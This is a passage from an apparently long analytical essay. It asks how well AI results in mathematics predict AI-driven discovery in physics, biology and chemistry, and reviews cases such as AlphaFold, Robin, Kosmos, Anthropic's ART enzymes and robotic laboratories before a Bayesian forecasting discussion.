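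*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) found something similar. Models had to choose between the real summary of a study and a version with an altered result. They chose correctly about 81% of the time, compared with 63% for human experts and 50% for chance. This task is easier than forecasting from a bare research plan, because there are only two options and the rest of a real summary may contain hints about the result.

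GPT-4 and the open models in the neuroscience study were weak at mathematics by the standards of 2026, so their ability to forecast experiments didn't come from skill at proving hard theorems. It presumably came from regularities they had absorbed from the scientific literature. This is promising for AI in empirical science, since better forecasts mean fewer wasted experiments, but it counts against using AI progress in mathematics to predict when progress in empirical science will come.

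### A formula for gluons

Theoretical physics is a useful halfway case between mathematics and empirical science. Researchers can check many of its claims by calculation alone, but its equations are meant to describe the real world. The field's best-documented example from early 2026 concerns gluons, the particles that carry the strong nuclear force.

Physicists calculate the probability of each possible collision from a number called its amplitude. Every gluon has one of two helicities, plus or minus. A standard argument implies that, at the simplest level of approximation, the amplitude for one minus gluon and any number of plus gluons is zero. *Single-minus gluon tree amplitudes are nonzero* (Guevara, Lupsasca and colleagues, 2026) shows that this argument fails if the gluons' momenta line up in a certain way. They can do so in Klein space, which has two dimensions of time and two of space,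 but not in ordinary spacetime.

The physicists worked out the amplitudes for three, four, five and six gluons. The general expression for six already had 32 terms. For one incoming gluon that decays into several outgoing ones, the expressions became much shorter and a pattern appeared. GPT-5.2 Pro proposed a formula for any number *n* of gluons:

*A*ₙ = (1/2^(*n* − 2)) × the product of (*s*(*m*, *m* + 1) + *s*(1, 2…*m*)) for *m* from 2 to *n* − 1.

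Each *s* is +1 or −1, depending on how two momenta, or sums of momenta, are arranged. With three gluons, the amplitude has one factor, half the sum of *s*(2, 3) and *s*(1, 2), and each additional gluon adds another factor. Every factor is half the sum of two signs, so it is −1, 0 or 1, and so is the product of the factors, which is the amplitude.

The conjecture-finding argument depends on guesses like this one, in which a model generalized from a few special cases. Klowden and Tao say models can often skip this step. A second, internal OpenAI model then proved the formula. The physicists checked it by hand with a recursion equivalent to adding up all the standard diagrams. They also confirmed that it has several properties that any such amplitude must have, including the correct behaviour when one gluon's energy approaches zero.

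OpenAI publicly described the result as a "formal proof", and Huschenbeth (2026), in *OpenAI Result in Theoretical Physics*, asked other Lean users whether this meant a proof in Lean. David Michael Roberts replied that it was probably an ordinary written proof, since physicists use the phrase loosely and a Lean version would have required formalizing a good deal of particle physics first.

Harvard Gazette's *Can a chatbot be a co-author?* (2026) reports that Andrew Strominger of Harvard chose a problem on which he and his colleagues had stalled, but which they understood well enough to state clearly. The internal model took 12 hours to find its proof, and the group spent a week checking the solution and writing the paper. Strominger said they might have found the trick the next day, or never. Alex Lupsasca, who works for OpenAI, called it the first significant discovery in theoretical physics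 by an AI.

Other physicists have taken the result seriously. *Single-minus graviton tree amplitudes are nonzero* (2026) extends it to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. *Positive Singularities and Volumes in Scattering Amplitudes* (2026) cites it as confirming an earlier conjecture that these amplitudes are nonzero for special momenta, so the loophole wasn't entirely unexpected. The formula would still fail the Birch test on automaticity, because physicists chose the question, the variables and the region where the pattern was visible. Nobody can test the formula in a particle collider, since real gluons don't exist in Klein space.

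### Fifty problems with answers, and one without

By October 2026 models could do far more of this kind of calculation. Suvrat Raju, a physicist in Bangalore, and his collaborators collected 50 small, unpublished research results, so that models couldn't have memorized the answers. Each would take an expert most of a day. According to *GPT-6-Astra решила 49 из 50 задач по теоретической физике* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, GPT-6-Astra solved 49 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46. Turning off internet access made little difference.

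The researchers first scored Astra at nearly 90%. unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026) reports that they then had Astra compare its solutions with the human ones, and it found subtle mistakes in several of the human solutions. The physicist Andreas Karch admitted that one of the mistakes was his. If the team rechecked only the questions where model and human disagreed, the correction could only raise the score. Even so, a score of 90% would be remarkable, and it is far above Astra's 32% on CritPt, where models have no tools.

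The one failure was on the only problem described as asking for a law from data, which was to recover the differential equation behind a given curve. No other model solved it either, but the question was ambiguous, which may explain the failures better than its difficulty does.

The collection tested whether models could apply known methods to problems with definite answers. Raju doesn't plan another, because the participants have already contributed the hardest well-defined calculations they could. According to the iXBT article, models are still worse at choosing an important problem, finding the right question and recognising when to change direction.

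A longer project with Astra appeared the same month. Nathaniel Craig, a particle physicist visiting OpenAI, used it to work on an old problem in defining the weak nuclear force on a lattice, a grid of points that stands in for continuous space. Peter Woit notes in *AI and Chiral Fermions* that Craig had apparently never published on lattice theory. Craig proposed a strategy and revised it over several rounds with Astra and outside experts. Astra then took the lead in writing the proof. Woit, usually a harsh critic of OpenAI's physics, found this use of AI as a mathematical collaborator quite interesting.

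The most ambitious attempt, *An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026), came on 25 November and proposes a quantum theory of gravity for empty space. Physicists have no agreed way of combining quantum mechanics with Einstein's general relativity, and the usual calculation method produces infinities that they can't remove. Chandrasekaran starts from null cones, the surfaces that light traces as it spreads from a point or converges on one. He solves the classical equations that restrict the gravitational field on these surfaces before turning the remaining variables into quantum ones.

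He reports a finite answer for a process in which a pair of gravitons appears and disappears, where the usual expansion gives an infinite one. He also obtains Einstein's equations at low energies and the known formula for a black hole's entropy, which is proportional to the area of its horizon. Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026) reports that he works for OpenAI and used about 400 million tokens over several months. He says the scientist chooses the question and the physical assumptions and judges whether an answer matters, while AI agents calculate, try alternatives and review arguments.

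The paper's most precise check concerns a small correction to the entropy. For a large black hole of fixed mass, Chandrasekaran gets a correction of 106/45 times the logarithm of the horizon's area. The physicist Ashoke Sen had obtained the same number by another method. This is encouraging, but Chandrasekaran was recovering a known answer. He also takes a crucial factor of 53/45 from a standard calculation of graviton fluctuations. Sen's method relies on the same kind of calculation, so the two results aren't fully independent.

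Critics responded within days. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony*, Jonathan Oppenheim of University College London wrote that the paper doesn't come close to a quantum theory of gravity and solves none of the serious problems. He had also asked Claude to review the paper, and Claude listed more than ten faults. Woit called the paper worthless and a publicity stunt. Hontas Farmer, an astrophysicist in Chicago, objected that the paper contains no testable hypothesis.

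A more specific objection appears in *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026), also from iXBT. In general relativity, the laws can't depend on anyone's choice of coordinates. A critic says that the paper assumes its quantum theory has this symmetry without proving that any consistent theory meets all its conditions. If the critic is right, the problem also affects Chandrasekaran's argument that a bounded region has only finitely many independent states, which uses the same symmetry. Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* notes that a footnote calls one step in that argument heuristic, and that Oppenheim supports a rival theory.

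The objections deserve weight, but most came quickly, and a list of faults from Claude isn't a refutation. It would be premature to call the theory wrong, and more premature to call it a discovery about nature. Science 2.0's *AI Cannot "Solve" Quantum Gravity Or All Of Physics* (2026), written by a theoretical physicist a few days before the preprint appeared, argues that the field already has sophisticated candidates, including string theory and loop quantum gravity, but lacks the experimental evidence to choose among them, which another candidate doesn't supply. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri observed more kindly that the preprint contains work that would once have taken years.

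### Which parts carry over?

The ability to derive consequences carries over best. The 50 unpublished problems are strong evidence that a model can work out what an accepted physical theory implies, much as it works out what axioms imply. This helps more in sciences whose theories determine more. A cosmologist can ask what a proposed law implies for the light of distant galaxies, but a cell biologist often has no equations to derive anything from.

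Models can also generate both mathematical conjectures and empirical hypotheses, but their results in mathematics are a poor guide to how valuable the hypotheses will be in a laboratory. Some false hypotheses pass experimental tests, so a laboratory needs a model whose hypotheses are often true to begin with. The forecasting studies suggest that models can partly meet this need, though they seem to have learned to do so by reading about experiments.

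There is much less evidence that AI can choose good representations. People defined the slope of a knot, selected the region where the gluon formula became simple, and decided to describe gravity on null cones. OpenAI's unit-distance proof is the best counterexample, since the model itself brought in algebraic number theory. But a mathematician who chooses an unhelpful representation usually gets stuck and has to try another. The orbit-predicting network never got stuck, because its representation was good enough for every prediction that training rewarded. A scientist may likewise not discover that they chose the wrong variables until someone asks a new kind of question.

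Nobody has yet shown that AI systems can judge importance well in mathematics, so there isn't an established skill to transfer. Poor judgment is also more expensive in a laboratory. Mathematicians can leave most of OpenAI's 722 October manuscripts unread, but a laboratory that lets a model choose 722 experiments has to pay for all of them before it learns which were worth doing.

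## What has AI achieved where a laboratory had to confirm it?

Laboratories were confirming discoveries made by machines well before any AI system could prove a hard theorem. The robot scientist Adam identified the functions of yeast genes in 2009, and by 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold could predict the shapes of most proteins it was tested on. Systems built on language models came later, and their record is harder to judge.

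### Adam and the missing genes

For some known reactions in yeast cells, biochemists had not identified the genes that code for the enzymes. For each reaction, Adam looked up genes that code for the enzyme in other organisms and searched the yeast genome for similar ones. It then took a yeast strain lacking the suspected gene, worked out which nutrients should make that strain grow differently from normal yeast, and had its robots grow both. It could start more than a thousand of these experiments a day.

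King's team reported in Science that Adam had tested 20 hypotheses about 13 enzymes. Twelve hypotheses for which the team knew of no earlier evidence passed at the usual 5% level. If all 20 had been false, we would expect only about one to pass. The researchers then tested some of the conclusions by hand, using proteins made from three of the genes, and confirmed them. They also searched the literature again and found strong evidence, missing from Adam's database, that six of the 20 hypotheses were right, which gave them an accidental check on Adam's method. The same search revealed one probable mistake.

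Adam used logic to derive its predictions, but the deductions were short, and computers could already do them. Adam depended much more on a good map of yeast metabolism, a library of strains that each lacked one gene, and a measurement that a machine could read without help. *Autonomous Research Agents* points out that Adam's builders also had it record each hypothesis and its origin in machine-readable form, so that anyone could audit a claim. However, the builders did nearly all of the checking themselves.

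King's next robot, Eve, screened compounds for possible drugs and used each set of results to choose the next tests. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) reports that researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden have added language models and automated reasoning to Eve and used it to study yeast. The new system proposes biological questions, recommends experiments and evaluates the results. People still set the research priorities and work out what the results mean for biology, according to Origo's *Már a laborban is terjeszkedik az MI* (2026). People and the machine divided the work in roughly the same way in 2009, though the new system can draw on much more of the literature.

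### AlphaFold and the blind trials

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape can take a laboratory months or years. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on the sequences and shapes of about 170,000 proteins that experimenters had measured over half a century and deposited in a public database.

Structural biologists also had a scoring rule ready. Every two years since 1994, the organizers of a competition called CASP have collected proteins whose shapes experimenters have measured but not yet published. Teams receive only the amino-acid sequences and submit predictions. The assessors lay each prediction over the measured structure and calculate

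score = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4,

where *P*ₐ is the percentage of amino acids that lie within *a* ångströms of their measured positions. (An ångström is about the width of a hydrogen atom.) A prediction with 80% of its amino acids within 1 ångström, 92% within 2, 98% within 4 and all of them within 8 would score 92.5. In 2020 AlphaFold's median score was 92.4, and the organizers consider a score of about 90 comparable to an experiment.

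AlphaFold has better outside confirmation than any other system in this section, because it was tested against answers that existed but that no competitor could have seen. Experimenters also soon found it useful. Andrei Lupas, a biologist in Tübingen who was one of the assessors, had spent about ten years trying to interpret X-ray data from one protein, and his group solved the structure in half an hour with AlphaFold's prediction. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold.

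AlphaFold automated one step of science. King notes that people chose the problem, the form of the inputs and outputs, the training data and the measure of success, and that a predictive model doesn't choose questions or design experiments to settle them. But the step was hard, and AlphaFold mastered it while language models still failed at school arithmetic. This counts against version (a) of the inference, in which mathematics leads and science follows, and fits version (d), in which progress depends on the verifier. However, few other fields have anything like the 170,000 measured structures AlphaFold was trained on.

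### From a list of hypotheses to a dish of cells

Language models can work in fields without such a database because they are trained on the literature. Google announced its AI co-scientist in February 2025. Its several agents propose biomedical hypotheses, criticize one another's proposals, rank them and refine the best. Scientists tested some of these hypotheses in three areas.

The first was acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. The system suggested existing drugs that might work against it, and oncologists chose five from its list for testing. Three of them inhibited leukaemia cells in the laboratory. The system later suggested KIRA6, a compound with no earlier evidence in this disease, and it also inhibited the cells. Many compounds that kill cancer cells in a dish fail in patients, so these results justify further experiments but not yet a treatment.

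Gary Peltz of Stanford ran a more informative test on liver fibrosis, the build-up of scar tissue. He tried drugs against three targets the system had proposed, along with two drugs he had chosen himself. Drugs for two of the system's targets reduced scarring in miniature livers grown from human cells, but neither of his own choices did. Five choices are too few to show that the system picks better than an expert, but few other studies of this kind include a human's choices for comparison.

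In the third test, José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London asked the AI co-scientist how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. After years of work, they had found that the DNA, packed in its own protein shell, takes tails from different viruses and uses them to enter different bacteria, but they had not yet published this answer. Two days later, the system ranked the right explanation first. The match became less surprising when New Scientist pointed out that the group had published a crucial part of the answer in 2023. Penadés acknowledged that the pieces were already in print. Even so, the system had combined them correctly, which his group's competitors had not done.

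FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, gave its system Robin a larger share of the work. Robin's task was to find a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness.

1. Robin read the literature and proposed helping the cells behind the retina to clear away debris, a job they do less well in the disease. It also proposed a laboratory test for this and a list of drugs to try.
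2. People ran the test. Robin analysed the data and found that one of the drugs, which blocks an enzyme called ROCK, increased the clearing of debris.
3. Robin suggested measuring which genes the drug switched on. People did so, and Robin's analysis pointed to a gene that helps cells to pump out fats.
4. Robin proposed more drugs, and people tested those too. The best was ripasudil, another ROCK blocker, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

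The result is a promising use for an existing drug, ripasudil, supported by experiments on cultured cells, but nobody has yet shown that it helps patients with the disease. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, argues that when several specialized agents share the work, the human scientist's role can shrink to setting the objective, prompting the system and supervising it. That fairly describes the reasoning in Robin's case, but it leaves out the people who grew the cells, ran the assays and noticed when something went wrong in the lab.

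### Kosmos and the trouble with interpretation

FutureHouse's commercial spin-off, Edison Scientific, followed Robin with Kosmos in November 2025. A person gives Kosmos a dataset and an objective, and for up to 12 hours its agents analyse the data, search the literature and propose hypotheses, using a shared record of what they have found. Kosmos does no experiments. An average run involves about 1,500 papers and 42,000 lines of code. Each statement in the report cites the code or paper behind it, which made an audit possible.

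Independent scientists checked 102 statements from three reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. The accuracy depended heavily on the kind of statement.

| Kind of statement | Judged accurate |
|---|---|
| Result of a data analysis | 85.5% |
| Claim about the literature | 82.1% |
| Synthesis or interpretation | 57.9% |

These percentages imply that the auditors saw only 19 statements of the last kind and accepted 11, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 35% to 80%. But the gap between 57.9% and 85.5% is probably too large to be chance. We should expect such a gap because Kosmos can partly check an analysis by confirming that the program runs without errors and reproduces the same number, but it has no comparable way to check its interpretation of that number.

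Even 85.5% is low for a long argument. If a conclusion needed ten analyses, and each had an independent 85.5% chance of being right, all ten would be right only 21% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, and some don't matter, but errors don't accumulate this way in a proof checked by Lean.

Edison highlighted seven discoveries from Kosmos. Three reproduced findings from manuscripts that Kosmos had not accessed during its runs, and Edison described the other four as new. The three reproductions are better evidence, for the same reason that AlphaFold's blind trials were. However, those manuscripts could still have influenced the training of Kosmos's underlying models.

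### Who discovered the repeats?

The most disputed claim of 2026 also came from searching existing data. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats*, published on 23 September 2026, announced the company's new biology laboratory and its first result. The system involves a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, whereas cells normally copy DNA into RNA.

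Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search public databases for interesting, uncharacterized examples of these enzymes. Goel (2026), in *Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system*, reports that about 950 agents examined more than 200,000 of the enzymes in 21 hours. The agents found 3,500 candidate systems and selected 20 for detailed reports. One agent, reading the raw DNA beside one of the enzymes' genes, noticed a sequence that repeated at regular intervals. It counted the repeats, measured the gaps and searched the literature for earlier descriptions. The repeats resemble those in CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for gene editing.

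Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that an ordinary program would probably have missed the pattern, because programs for searching genomes sort what they find by features specified in advance. Such programs can't flag an oddity that nobody thought to specify. Human experts can notice such oddities, but can't read billions of sequences. The researchers named the family ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Each system has the enzyme, a partner gene and a row of repeated units about 200 DNA letters long. The systems occur mainly in unusually large viruses that infect bacteria.

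People then did the laboratory work. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, Anthropic's scientists first re-examined data from a 2022 experiment in which other researchers had recorded the RNA that one such virus produces during an infection. The repeats had produced many short RNA molecules. The scientists then put the repeats into *E. coli* bacteria and saw short RNAs again. These experiments confirmed that the repeats produce RNA, but the scientists haven't shown that the enzyme is active or that it uses those RNAs. The new gene-editing mechanism that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said they suspected is therefore still unconfirmed.

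Within days of the announcement, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same systems for four years. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports that he first found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified their associated RNAs more than a year before the announcement, using the same 2022 data. He had not published any of this, but he had uploaded drafts of his dissertation and a manuscript about the enzymes to Claude. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the ART system, that Claude had not been trained on users' conversations, and that its biologists have no access to them.

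Mestre offers two explanations in Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, though he doesn't claim to have proof that Anthropic used his work. Information about his research may have reached the model in training, or, as he thinks more likely, the search involved much more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin makes the related point that four of the six people behind the result are senior molecular biologists.

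Anthropic's best evidence for autonomy is its record of the agents' sessions, in which Claude finds the repeats by reading the DNA. The researchers also traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This evidence makes it plausible that Claude noticed the pattern, but it doesn't rule out that something in the model's training led it to pick out one enzyme from 200,000. Outsiders can't check this without seeing the training data. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge's suspicions about OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof are hard to settle for the same reason.

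Mestre's account casts doubt on whether the finding was new but makes it more credible. If two groups independently noticed the same repeats and RNAs, the pattern is unlikely to be a mistake, though both relied on the 2022 data and would share any fault in it. Even without Mestre's account, the finding is only partly new. Diario TI's *Anthropic usa agentes de Claude para hallar un patrón biológico inédito* notes that a 2021 paper in the Journal of Virology had already described a reverse transcriptase of this kind in one of the large viruses, along with a neighbouring stretch of DNA that codes for no protein. Claude's contribution was to recognize the repeats and connect them with the enzyme and the partner gene.

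The agents received only a broad direction and had to judge what was interesting, which Gustavo Sudre of King's College London calls a real shift. But he also told CNN that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. For example, scientists noticed CRISPR's repeated DNA sequences in 1987 but didn't turn them into a gene-editing tool until 25 years later.

### Letting the model choose the experiments

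Other projects have connected a language model directly to robots, so that it can act on its own results. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with an automated laboratory in Boston, reported using GPT-5 to make a protein more cheaply. They used cell-free synthesis, which produces proteins in liquid taken from broken cells instead of in living ones. Salts, sugars, amino acids and other ingredients must be added to the liquid, and small changes in the recipe affect both its cost and the protein yield.

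GPT-5 designed plates of reactions, and a program rejected any that the robots couldn't carry out. The robots mixed the remaining reactions and measured the protein. GPT-5 then analysed the data and designed the next round. People prepared and loaded the ingredients and improved the laboratory protocol. After six rounds and more than 36,000 different reactions, the cost of the protein had fallen 40%, from $698 per gram with the best earlier method to $422.

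No other project here has come as close to the number of attempts a theorem prover makes. This many attempts were possible because the reactions were tiny, took only hours, and produced a glowing protein whose yield a machine could measure from its brightness. The companies tested only that protein and one type of cell extract, and the improved mixture may not work as well with others. Ginkgo now sells the mixture, which lets other laboratories test it, but the sale itself doesn't independently confirm the result.

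It is also unclear how much GPT-5's reasoning contributed. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes a robot chemist that in 2020 searched a ten-variable space for better light-driven catalysts without a language model. To measure what the reasoning added, the companies would have to give an ordinary optimization program the same robots and the same 36,000 reactions.

A chemistry project in October 2026 gave the model more freedom. Google and the start-up Molecule.one combined the Gemini 4 Argon model with Maria, Molecule.one's platform for planning and running experiments, and asked for a promising new research direction. According to IT之家's *从提出构想到试验分析，AI 已能自主推进化学发现*, the project began on 2 October, and within three days the system proposed removing a single nitrogen atom from a molecule so that two common building blocks would join through a carbon–carbon bond. Many drugs contain structures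 of this type. The companies had given the system some guidance, including that all the steps should take place in one container to save money.

On 12 October the AI system Maria planned 384 experiments in 30 minutes, and chemists adjusted the plan. The robots started on 14 October, and Maria had analysed the results by 20 October. Almost none of the experiments had removed the nitrogen. Chemists examined the products and found that two ingredients used in nearly all the experiments reacted badly with each other, which neither they nor Maria had predicted.

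One of the 384 did work, and it didn't contain the incompatible pair. The chemists ran their own checks, then had the system plan another round with a replacement ingredient and other changes. This time 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. In the last round, the robots ran the whole procedure in one container seven times, and it worked six times. By 1 November the team had shown that the reaction works on a wide range of starting materials.

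This may be the best example so far of a language model taking part in nearly every stage of an experimental discovery. The laboratory's chemists were still valuable, because when the first round failed, they found out why by running extra tests on the products. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that the AI system misinterpreted some of the papers it cited. The team has published a preprint, but no outside laboratory seems to have repeated the reaction yet.

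AutoDNA, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, automates more of the laboratory. Freedom Bunker's *China’s New ‘AutoDNA’ AI Lab Needs Humans For Just Two Chores* (2026), which summarizes an early November paper in Nature, reports that a group of AI agents designs and runs DNA experiments from a single typed request. Robotic arms move samples among more than 20 types of equipment. People only restock the ingredients and service the machines.

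The laboratory passed four tests. It matched the yields that experts had achieved in making DNA with enzymes, and it ran several procedures at once 3.2 times faster. It stored a digital file in DNA and recovered it exactly. It also found a cancer mutation called KRAS G13D that clinicians had already detected. These tests are convincing because each result could be compared with something known, such as the original file or the clinicians' finding, but for the same reason none of them produced a new claim about nature. AutoDNA is strong evidence that AI agents can run a complicated laboratory, but it does not yet show whether they would choose worthwhile experiments.

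### Can a model lend someone its skill?

Most laboratories don't have such robots, so people have to apply a model's knowledge in the lab themselves. Hong and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works in a randomized trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together represented a virology procedure. Half could use language models and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet.

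The preregistered primary endpoint was completing the core sequence of tasks. Four participants with language models did so (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%). The trial therefore found no sign of a benefit on this measure, but so few people finished that it could have missed even a doubling of the rate.

The group with language models did better on four of the five separate tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%. The researchers also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so language models could have reduced the chance of success by about a quarter or more than doubled it. The estimate also deserves less weight than a planned one because the researchers decided to calculate it after seeing the data.

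This trial shows that in 2025, advice from models with high scores on biology questions didn't make most beginners competent experimenters in a few weeks. It didn't test whether AI can do laboratory science, although people sometimes cite it as evidence that AI can't. The participants were novices, the tasks had known solutions, and the models only gave advice. An experienced technician might get much more from the same advice, and a robot doesn't need to learn how to hold a pipette. The models dated from mid-2025, when AI's best mathematical result was an olympiad gold medal, and no similar trial with 2026 models has appeared.

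### How does the record compare with mathematics?

Mathematics is far ahead by any simple count of results. OpenAI's October release alone contained hundreds, many with Lean proofs, and more have followed. In the late-November issue of a weekly newsletter, *AI #196*, thezvi reports that Claude and Levent Alpöge have proved the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a claim that would need careful outside checking. By comparison, the language-model systems in this section have produced a few drug candidates that work on cells, a cheaper recipe for one protein, a new chemical reaction and a genetic system of unknown function. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) accepts that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI systems, but describes the full cycle from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis as still often anecdotal.

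The limiting factor was different from case to case.

| Case | What the machine decided | Who did the laboratory work | Check from outside the team | What limited it most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | which genes to test, and how | robots | earlier evidence for six hypotheses | the narrow domain people had built |
| AlphaFold | the predicted shape | experimenters, beforehand | blind trials | measured data |
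| AI co-scientist | hypotheses and their ranking | people | one match with an unpublished finding | confirmation |
| Robin | hypotheses, drugs and analysis | people | no replication reported | hands-on work and confirmation |
| Kosmos | analysis and interpretation | nobody | audit of 102 statements | interpretation |
| OpenAI and Ginkgo | recipes | robots, with people's help | no replication reported | range of proteins tested |
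| ART enzymes | which sequences looked odd | people | overlapping work in Copenhagen | finding out what the system does |
| Google and Molecule.one | research direction and most experiments | mainly robots | no replication reported | chemical judgement |
| AutoDNA | experimental steps | robots | known answers | untested on open questions |

Yuval Elani of Imperial College London blames the limits of robotics for much of this. He told CNN that "Biology is not maths" and that robots are nowhere near able to do the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. AutoDNA suggests this is too pessimistic for standard DNA work, though perhaps not for the one-off tasks he had in mind. But better robots wouldn't have fixed every problem in the table. Kosmos used no robots and still misinterpreted its results. The Molecule.one project nearly failed because of a mistake in chemical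 reasoning, and chemists rescued it.

The two fields differ less in AI autonomy than the counts suggest. People steered OpenAI's agents towards the Navier–Stokes problem, whereas in the Molecule.one project people set a broad goal and the system chose the specific reaction. The chemistry project was therefore more autonomous in choosing its question, but less autonomous in getting past its worst obstacle.

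The comparison is unfair to experimental science because a minor Erdős problem and AlphaFold each count as one result. If each correct protein structure counted separately, AlphaFold's results would far outnumber those in mathematics. Some of the gap also comes from the age of the models. OpenAI's autumn theorems came from its newest unreleased models, whereas Google built the AI co-scientist on a model from 2024 and Ginkgo's robots worked with one from 2025.

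Comparing published AI results in mathematics with those from laboratories is unfair to mathematics in at least one way. Google DeepMind and OpenAI have both disclosed, for some of their mathematics runs, roughly how many problems their systems attempted. Companies that announce laboratory successes seldom say how many research projects they abandoned. Molecule.one's 384 experiments show how often attempts failed within one project, but not how many other ideas failed. The published laboratory record may therefore look better than the systems' ordinary performance.

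The time needed to confirm a result is the hardest difference to allow for when comparing mathematics with empirical science. A computer can check a formal proof on the day a model writes it, but doctors will need to follow patients for a year or more to find out whether ripasudil slows macular degeneration. A correct hypothesis from 2025 could easily still be unconfirmed at the end of 2026.

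## How far should a result in mathematics move a forecast about science?

Suppose you give a 50% chance to each of two explanations for AI's progress in research. Either models are acquiring a general ability to do research (version (b) of the inference), or they are getting good at whatever a computer can check exactly and with little computation (version (d)). Then a model solves a famous open problem.

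How far this should move you depends on how much more likely the result was under one explanation than under the other. The numbers that follow are invented. If general research ability is driving progress, say the chance of seeing such a result by now was 0.8. If cheap exact checking is driving it, say the chance was 0.7. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × 0.8/0.7.

Multiplying even odds by the likelihood ratio, 0.8/0.7, gives odds of 8 to 7, so your belief in general research ability rises from 50% to 53%.

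Suppose a model proposes a batch of hypotheses in a field with no fast checks. An outside laboratory tests them without knowing which came from the model, and most turn out to be right. Suppose the chance of this is 0.6 if general research ability explains the model's success in mathematics, and 0.15 if fast checking does. The likelihood ratio is 4, so your belief in general research ability rises from 50% to 80%. The laboratory result was less likely than the theorem under both explanations, but it raises your belief nine times as much.

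The forecast also depends on what each explanation implies for science. Suppose AI has a 60% chance of running most of some experimental field by 2040 if models have general research ability, and a 20% chance if they don't. Your forecast starts at 40%. The solved problem raises it to 41%, and the blind test would raise it to 52%.

Readers may dispute any of these inputs, and some matter more than others.

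| Reader's position | Belief in general ability after the solved problem | After the blind test instead |
|---|---|---|
| The numbers above | 53% | 80% |
| Starts at 20% instead of 50% | 22% | 50% |
| Starts at 80% | 82% | 94% |
| Cheap checking made the solved problem only 0.4 likely | 67% | 80% |
| Cheap checking made the laboratory success 0.4 likely | 53% | 60% |

The most reasonable dispute is over the 0.7. The unit-distance proof used tools from a distant field, and mathematicians checked it by reading, so someone impressed by it might put the number at 0.4 or lower. On the other side, DeBardeleben notes that OpenAI's agents could use Lean when they produced the ten August results, so those results are about what we would expect when checking is easy.

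With the original numbers, a failure in mathematics would have been more informative than a success. If models had stalled at olympiad problems, your belief in general ability would have fallen from 50% to 40%.

You also can't apply the same ratio to every new theorem. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) identified 717 named open problems in papers that made substantial use of AI, though a language model assigned the labels and nobody verified the claimed solutions. By autumn, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), AI had solved or helped to solve ten of the 49 open problems in Epoch AI's FrontierMath collection, including one of the three classed as breakthroughs. If you treated 100 solved problems as independent evidence with a ratio of 8/7 each, you would reach odds of more than 600,000 to 1. But the results come from a few similar models, so once you have seen several, the next is likely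 under either explanation and should hardly change your forecast.

### The chess precedent

In 1958 the AI pioneers Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual effort. That year Simon and Newell also predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Dean and Naibo (2024) quote this prediction at the start of *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*.

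It took 39 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second and could do nothing but play chess. The forecast about chess came true late, but the inference from chess was wrong. It rested on the assumption that a machine without general intelligence had almost no chance of becoming champion, when a fast search with exact rules was enough.

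The precedent is imperfect because Deep Blue was a chess machine, whereas a general-purpose model found the unit-distance proof. Some of what people learned from board games eventually carried over to mathematics, since AlphaProof's tree search resembles the one in DeepMind's chess and Go programs. But mathematics also has exact rules, so this transfer is what we would expect if AI progress depends on how easily results can be checked.

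Dean and Naibo argue that the AI results in mathematics up to 2024 were also brute-force search, and so could settle only statements of low logical complexity. The unit-distance proof fits this description poorly because it required an infinite family of arrangements, which nobody could have found by checking cases one at a time.

### What the olympiad bet was supposed to show

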